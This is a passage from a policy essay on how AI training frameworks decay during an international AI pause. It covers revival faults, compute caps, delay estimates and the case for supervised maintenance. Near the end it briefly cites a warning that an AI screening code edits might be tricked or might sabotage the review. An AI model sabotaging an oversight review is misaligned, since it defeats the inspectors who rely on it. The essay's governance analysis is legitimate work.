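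The pre-training curve didn't cover two later stages. Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and instructions, and then on 50 billion tokens of longer text. Pre-training used sequences of 8,192 tokens and the last stage used sequences of about 65,000, so an error in handling long text wouldn't have shown up earlier. Reinforcement learning, which many developers use after these stages, is even more sensitive. It amplifies tiny numerical differences between the program that trains the model and the one that generates its answers, according to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*.

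The reproduction also provides little evidence about much larger models, because it used about one six-hundredth of the GPU-hours Liang and colleagues give for Llama 3.1. It couldn't test expert parallelism either, because Olmo 3 isn't a mixture-of-experts model.

An engineer could check the later part of the curve, where the learning rate is low, without repeating the whole run by loading several of Ai2's intermediate checkpoints and training briefly from each. The engineer would first have to convert the checkpoints to the revived framework's format, and the check would work best if they included the optimiser state. Short runs would still miss faults that build up slowly.

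### Hangs and uneven compilation

Some faults appear only when many processes have to coordinate. Each GPU normally has its own process, and all the processes in a group must call the same communication operations in the same order. NCCL doesn't check that they do, so a mismatch can hang the run until PyTorch's timer stops it, by default after ten minutes.

PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* reports that almost all such timeouts at Meta happened because processes had fallen out of step, so a longer timer wouldn't have helped. More than 60% began on the CPU side, for example when one process got stuck loading data or took a different path through the code. Network and hardware faults accounted for 20–30%. Three of the four frameworks behind these figures train recommendation systems, so the shares may differ for language models.

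Compilation can also put processes out of sync. With torch.compile, each process compiles the model separately, and all of them must compile it the same way. If different data leads processes to compile the model differently, they may try to communicate in different orders. One process may also take so long to compile that the others time out.

Small tests are poor at finding such faults because a single odd process is enough to stop the run. If each process has an independent chance $p$ of diverging, the chance that at least one of $n$ processes does so is

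$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each process has a hypothetical one-in-10,000 chance of failing during a run, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 0.08% with 8 processes, 5% with 512 and 80% with 16,000. Real failures aren't fully independent, but a framework could still pass every test on one server and hang in most large runs.

PyTorch's developers are working on a fix in which one process compiles the model and sends the result to all the others. Their 2026 conference update describes this as a preview in torchtitan that supports Llama 3. Older frozen code doesn't have it, so its owner may have to do without torch.compile.

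Flight Recorder helps an engineer find the process at fault. Each process keeps a short history of its communication calls, including each call's type, size and number format, the code that issued it, and whether it has started or finished. When a timeout occurs, the processes save their histories, and fr_trace lines them up and lists the mismatches. Different sizes suggest wrong arguments, and different operations suggest that the processes took different paths through the code. If every process started the operation and none finished, the network is a likely cause. In one case at Meta, a faulty condition that depended on each process's data had caused some processes to skip a sum of performance statistics.

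These tools may not work on another vendor's chips. On Aurora, Intel's communication library ignored torchtitan's time limit, so a hung run could use up the rest of its booked time. AuroraGPT's engineers wrote a program that ends any run that has printed nothing for a set period. On 23 May 2026, a run stopped printing after step 37, and the program ended it half an hour later. No error message identified the faulty server, so the software replaced one without knowing whether it was the right one and restarted the run, which reached step 296 before its time ran out. Before a long run on unfamiliar chips, an engineer should deliberately make one process skip a sum and confirm that the timer stops the run.

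### Checks under a compute cap

A pause could forbid the most informative check. The table applies the thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty to Olmo 3, using the training speeds and efficiencies that Ettinger and colleagues report. The figure for Zhang's run is slightly lower than an estimate that assumes the chip runs at half its peak speed.

| Pre-training run | Approximate operations | Status under the draft |
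|---|---|---|
| First 3% of the 7-billion-parameter curve | $1 \times 10^{22}$ | The most that needs no approval |
| Zhang's 23% | $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ | Needs approval |
| Full 7-billion-parameter curve | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | Needs approval |
| Full 32-billion-parameter curve | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned |

The first four checks need far less than $10^{22}$ operations, so only the draft's bandwidth limits could get in their way.

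Three percent of the smaller Olmo curve is about 43,000 steps, more than ten times as many as it took for the embedding bug to show up. Those steps would take about 17 days on 16 H100s, the most that the draft allows outside a monitored facility. An engineer could split the steps among several of Ai2's checkpoints to cover more of the curve. However, inspectors might count the operations used to train each checkpoint, which would put runs from the later checkpoints well above the limit for unapproved runs.

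Larger models would be much harder to check. The full 32-billion-parameter run is just over the ban's threshold, and it is small by current standards. Maintainers could reduce the problem by storing layer outputs, loss logs and checkpoints from large runs before a pause begins, so that engineers later need to run only the revived code, not the reference. Governments could also approve longer checks on condition that inspectors delete the resulting model, although the engineers would still know that the framework works. Without such an exception, engineers could fully test a revived framework on a frontier-sized model only by carrying out a banned training run.

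## Estimating the delay after one, three, five and ten years

A frozen framework delays a large training run in four ways. Its owner has to rebuild the old environment, port the code to the available chips and libraries, check it at scale, and then accept a lower speed than a maintained stack would reach. In days, the delay is

$$D = E + P + C + (s-1)\,T,$$

where $E$ is the time for rebuilding, $P$ for porting and $C$ for checking. $T$ is the length of the run on a maintained stack, and $s$ is how many times faster that stack is than the frozen one on the same chips. If $s$ is 1.41, a 90-day run takes about 127 days on the frozen stack, so the last term is 37 days.

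Adding up the time for each step somewhat overstates the delay because some steps can overlap. Rebuilding the old environment comes first because it supplies the reference results for every later edit. An engineer can then run the one-chip and one-server checks while porting, and only the checks across many servers have to wait for the last edit. The loss-curve comparison can continue during the real run, though a fault found late would waste all the chip time up to that point.

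Tuning can overlap with the run too, because a faster version of the code can resume from a checkpoint. Suppose a run would take 90 days on a maintained stack. The frozen code starts out 2.5 times slower, and after 30 days engineers switch to a version only 1.41 times slower. The first 30 days complete 12 days' worth of work, and the remaining 78 days' worth takes 110 days. The whole run lasts 140 days instead of 225.

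### How much speed a frozen stack gives up

The example throughout is Nvidia's June 2026 container, which Nvidia lists with Megatron Core 0.18, PyTorch 2.12 and CUDA 13.2. Nvidia's benchmark page, *Performance*, gives its training speed for Llama 3.1 405B as 1,413 tokens per second per GPU on 256 GB300 GPUs. The archived edition gives 999 for the November 2025 container on the same number of GB300 GPUs. The June container is therefore 1.41 times as fast, which matches torchtitan's 41% gain from other changes only by coincidence.

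Most of that improvement came from a new number format. The November result used an 8-bit format, and the June result used NVFP4, a 4-bit format that Blackwell chips support in hardware. When both containers used 8 bits, the speed rose only 5%, from 999 to 1,048. Nvidia reports that NVFP4 training on the GB200 was up to 1.4 times as fast as its earlier 8-bit benchmark entries. H100s, which don't have the 4-bit circuits, gained about 8% on the same Llama model in the nine months to June 2026.

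Maintenance alone would therefore have gained the November stack about 5%. The larger figure applies in comparison with someone who kept improving the software, for instance in a country outside the pause. It is also only a guide to future delays, because the June 2026 stack already includes NVFP4. Someone who kept that stack would fall 41% behind only if another improvement of that size were found.

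Mixture-of-experts models have gained more from ordinary engineering. Nvidia, discussing its MLPerf Training 6.0 results, reports that DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB300 became 1.3 times faster in three months. Its engineers merged GPU routines and removed points where the GPU waited for the CPU (more than 8%), hid more of the communication behind computation (8%), sped up the code that sends tokens to experts (5%) and evened out the work between pipeline stages (4%). Together, these gains multiply to about 1.27. Over six months, training became about 1.5 times faster.

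### The June 2026 stack, year by year

The original chips in this example are GB300s. The newer chips are Rubin after one year and unknown designs after that. Nobody has timed the revival of a large training framework, so many of the inputs are judgements.

| Input | Low to high | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run, $T$ | 90 days | Assumed |
| Speed ratio $s$, original chips | 1.05 to 1.41 | Measured over seven months, extrapolated to later years |
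| Speed ratio $s$, newer chips after one year | 1.05 to 1.5 | Low value extrapolated from Blackwell; high value measured on the GB300 over six months and extrapolated to Rubin |
| Speed ratio $s$, newer chips later | 1.41 to 2, 2.5 or 3 | Low value extrapolated, high values assumed |
| Rebuilding the environment | 2 to 120 days | Assumed |
| Porting, original chips | 0 to 90 days | Low value extrapolated from Nvidia's compatibility rules, high value assumed |
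| Porting, newer chips | 7 to 180 days | High value at three years extrapolated from the Blackwell transition, the rest assumed |
| Checking | 5 to 90 days | Low value extrapolated from the four-day Olmo 3 check, high value assumed |

The low values apply to an owner with a complete container, a recorded loss curve, strong coding agents and a few people who have trained large models. The high values apply to an owner who has the source code but must find old packages, learn the framework and diagnose hangs without help.

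PyTorch's own developers took almost three months to port it to Blackwell chips, and the table uses 90 days as the high value after three years. The table's estimates stop at 180 days because at some point writing a small new framework becomes quicker than porting an old one, though where that point lies is another guess.

Each cell gives the low and high values in days. The totals assume that there is no overlap and that enough chips still work for a maintained stack to finish in 90 days.

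| Revived after | Chips | Environment | Porting | Checking | Slower running | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Original | 2–14 | 0–7 | 5–21 | 5–37 | 12–79 |
| 1 year | Newer | 2–14 | 7–60 | 7–30 | 5–45 | 21–149 |
| 3 years | Original | 3–30 | 0–21 | 7–30 | 5–37 | 15–118 |
| 3 years | Newer | 3–30 | 14–90 | 10–45 | 37–90 | 64–255 |
| 5 years | Original | 7–60 | 0–45 | 7–45 | 5–37 | 19–187 |
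| 5 years | Newer | 7–60 | 30–150 | 14–60 | 37–135 | 88–405 |
| 10 years | Original | 14–120 | 7–90 | 14–60 | 5–37 | 40–307 |
| 10 years | Newer | 14–120 | 60–180 | 21–90 | 37–180 | 132–570 |

The ten-year estimates are the weakest. If the GB300 gets about nine years of official support, as the V100 did, that support will end before 2036, and the owner will need a stored driver and an operating system that can run it.

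The speed term could also be far worse than shown in the table. Nvidia reports that six months of its own tuning made DeepSeek-V3 training nearly ten times faster in JAX, another numerical library. But an owner who saw training start that slowly would stop and tune the code before continuing.

Porting to newer chips isn't always worth the effort. In the June 2026 container, a GB300 GPU trains Llama 3.1 405B 3.2 times as fast as an H100 when both use 8-bit precision. Suppose a later generation were faster than the GB300 by the same factor, but the frozen code ran on it 2.5 times slower than tuned code would. A run that takes 90 days on GB300s would then take about 70 days on the same number of new chips. Porting would take a month or more, which is longer than the 20 days saved. An owner with enough working GB300s should use them for a single run, and port only to train much larger models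 or to replace chips that have failed.

### Which inputs matter most

This table changes one input at a time from good to bad in the five-year case. The first three rows divide up the gap between the low and high totals, so they reflect the estimate's assumptions and are not new measurements. The surviving-chips row is in addition to that gap, because losing chips lengthens a run on any software.

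| Input | Change | Added delay, original chips | Added delay, newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored artefacts | Complete container to source code only | 98 days | 53 days |
| Coding agents | Strong agents to none | None | 120 days |
| Experienced engineers | A few to none | 38 days | 144 days |
| Surviving chips | 92% of the fleet to 65% | 41 days | None |

On the original chips, the stored artefacts matter most because a working container makes porting unnecessary and leaves agents little to do. The remaining 32-day difference between the two totals comes from faster methods that someone else might develop in the meantime, which good archives and engineers would not supply.

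On newer chips, people and agents matter most, and how the work would be divided between them is uncertain. The table assigns agents to porting, because they have done best in tests at editing code for changed interfaces, and engineers to checking and tuning. A good agent could take over some of the engineers' 144 days. An owner could also run several different agents on the same repair and keep whichever result passes the tests. Lin and colleagues found that this works better than a vote, since 62.7% of their Python repositories were repaired by at least one of the five systems, but only 45.1% by at least three. Someone would still have to spot any repair that passes its tests but trains badly.

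The range for surviving chips depends heavily on the failure rate. At the 30% annual failure rate in *GATE*, the 90-day run would take about 400 days, so lost chips would delay it more than any software problem in the table. Cui and colleagues estimated that large systems would need only a quarter as much spare capacity if each GPU server were available 99.9% of the time instead of 99.5%. Technicians who can quickly restart a failed server could therefore save nearly as much time as engineers who can tune the code.

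Access to chips matters even more for a party that breaks the agreement in secret. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* predicts that governments will locate and track a very large share of AI chips when a pause begins, which would make it hard for an evader to hide any. A party with a tenth of the chips in this example would need 900 days for the same run, even with perfectly maintained software.

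### Against a breakout target of two to three years

On original chips, the highest estimate after five years is 187 days, or 17–26% of a two-to-three-year breakout target. On newer chips after ten years, it is 570 days, or 52–78%. Rot could therefore add substantially to the breakout time of a party with no archive, no agents and no experienced staff.

A regulator can't count on facing such a party, so the low estimates are better for setting limits. The longest of these, 132 days, is at most 18% of the target. A government that planned ahead could shorten the delay further by rebuilding the environment and porting the code during the pause, since most of that work needs only a single server. After five years, only the checks at scale and the slower run would remain, which together take 51 to 195 days on newer chips.

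Some of that work could also happen during a withdrawal period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The low estimate is under four months in all but one row of the table. The 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft would cover even the ten-year high estimate for original chips.

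### The case for a maintenance exception

The case for adding a maintenance exception to the drafts begins with how the pause would end. Scher and colleagues intend their restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of success in solving alignment problems and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Finke expects the limit on training compute to rise in steps. At each step, someone would have to train a larger model than anyone had trained for years.

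A rotted framework would make those first models hard to judge. One AuroraGPT model scored near chance on school science questions because its normalisation weights were frozen, yet its loss looked reasonable. If a similar fault weakened the first model after a pause, inspectors might find few dangerous abilities and conclude that the training method was safe. A team that then fixed the fault could get a much more capable model from the same method. Alignment researchers also train models during a pause, and the same kinds of fault could distort their results.

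People might keep editing a framework after its official maintenance stops. Lin and colleagues counted 2,851 forks, or separately edited copies, created after maintenance ended on the 47 abandoned Python libraries in their benchmark. No single fork replaced the original. If the same happened to Megatron-LM, inspectors would have to track many private versions instead of reviewing one public version.

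Supporters of decay can reasonably answer the point about restarting by saying that a cautious restart doesn't need to be quick. A globally monitored project would have money, archives and trained staff, so its delay would be near the low estimates, perhaps three months after a five-year pause if it used newer chips. It could use that time for checks that the next stage would require anyway. Researchers who train small models can use the original container on old chips for years. The figures on forks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the abandoned libraries were ordinary packages that individuals could fix on a laptop. Far fewer people have a reason, or the hardware, to keep a framework for thousands of GPUs working.

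### The case for letting the code decay

Supporters of letting the code decay can argue that public code helps everyone, including groups that could never maintain it. For a small company or a group of academics with no archive, the delay on newer chips after a five-year pause might be about 405 days. That delay would require no enforcement and would give inspectors and whistleblowers more than a year to notice the project.

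A maintenance exception could also let research continue. The edits behind the 1.3-fold gain on DeepSeek-V3 include merged routines, fewer waits for the CPU and a better balance between pipeline stages, and a reviewer could easily mistake any of them for maintenance. Their combined effect on breakout time is about the same as giving every chip owner 30% more chips. Testing such edits doesn't require a large cluster. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, which is the size of a maintainer's ordinary test server and an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable.

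Decay mostly slows groups that are unlikely to have the thousands of chips they would need to make use of a working framework. A government preparing a breakout can secretly maintain a private copy of the framework, so its delay would be close to or below the low estimates. If regulators counted on a delay of 405 days and the real figure was 88, they would overestimate the breakout time by 317 days.

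A regulator who assumed a working framework and allowed fewer chips would avoid that error, and permitting maintenance would then not shorten the estimated delay. In practice, it would still remove an extra obstacle for groups without skilled staff. Software decay adds little protection if inspectors can find nearly every large cluster, but if many chips are missing, it could be one of the few obstacles left for a group that has them.

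### Supervised maintenance

A compromise would allow maintenance under inspection. The treaty body could classify the upkeep of existing frameworks as controlled research, which the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* allows under monitoring. Article IV of that draft lets the treaty body monitor permitted training runs, request checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Similar rules could cover the longer test runs that maintainers need.

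Several of the inspection methods Scher catalogues would suit a small team of maintainers. The team could submit its plans in advance, let inspectors review each release before publication, and work alongside a resident auditor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can push frontier AI forward, and the three frameworks depend on far fewer.

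Inspectors would need a test that separates repair from improvement, and the obvious one is speed. For the June 2026 stack on 256 GB300 GPUs, the record for Llama 3.1 405B is 1,413 tokens per second per GPU. An edit that restores that speed after a driver change is maintenance, and one that goes well beyond it is research. For a new chip, the treaty body could cap the framework at the same share of theoretical speed that it reached on the old chip. The cap would have to vary by type of model, since code that is well tuned for Llama may have plenty of room to improve on mixture-of-experts models. It would also miss edits that improve what a model learns from each operation, so reviewers would still have to read the code.

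An AI could screen the edits first, but Scher warns that inspectors would have to confirm that every edit went through the review, that nobody could trick the AI, and that the AI would not sabotage the review. A skilled maintainer could also develop a faster method on a permitted server and leave it out of the submitted code.

The treaty body would then have to decide who gets the repaired versions. Publishing them would keep the code working for everyone, including groups that couldn't repair it themselves. Keeping them in a closed archive, open only to monitored facilities, would let the public copies decay while preserving a tested framework for the restart. But one leak would undo the delay for an unskilled group that obtained the code, so chip limits should be strict enough to work even after a leak.

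Supervision would be hardest near the end of a pause with a fixed expiry date. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for a rapid expansion. Maintainers would have the same incentive. They could reasonably ask to test on 10,000 chips to prepare for an orderly restart, but the test would also shorten the breakout time of anyone who planned to leave the agreement early.
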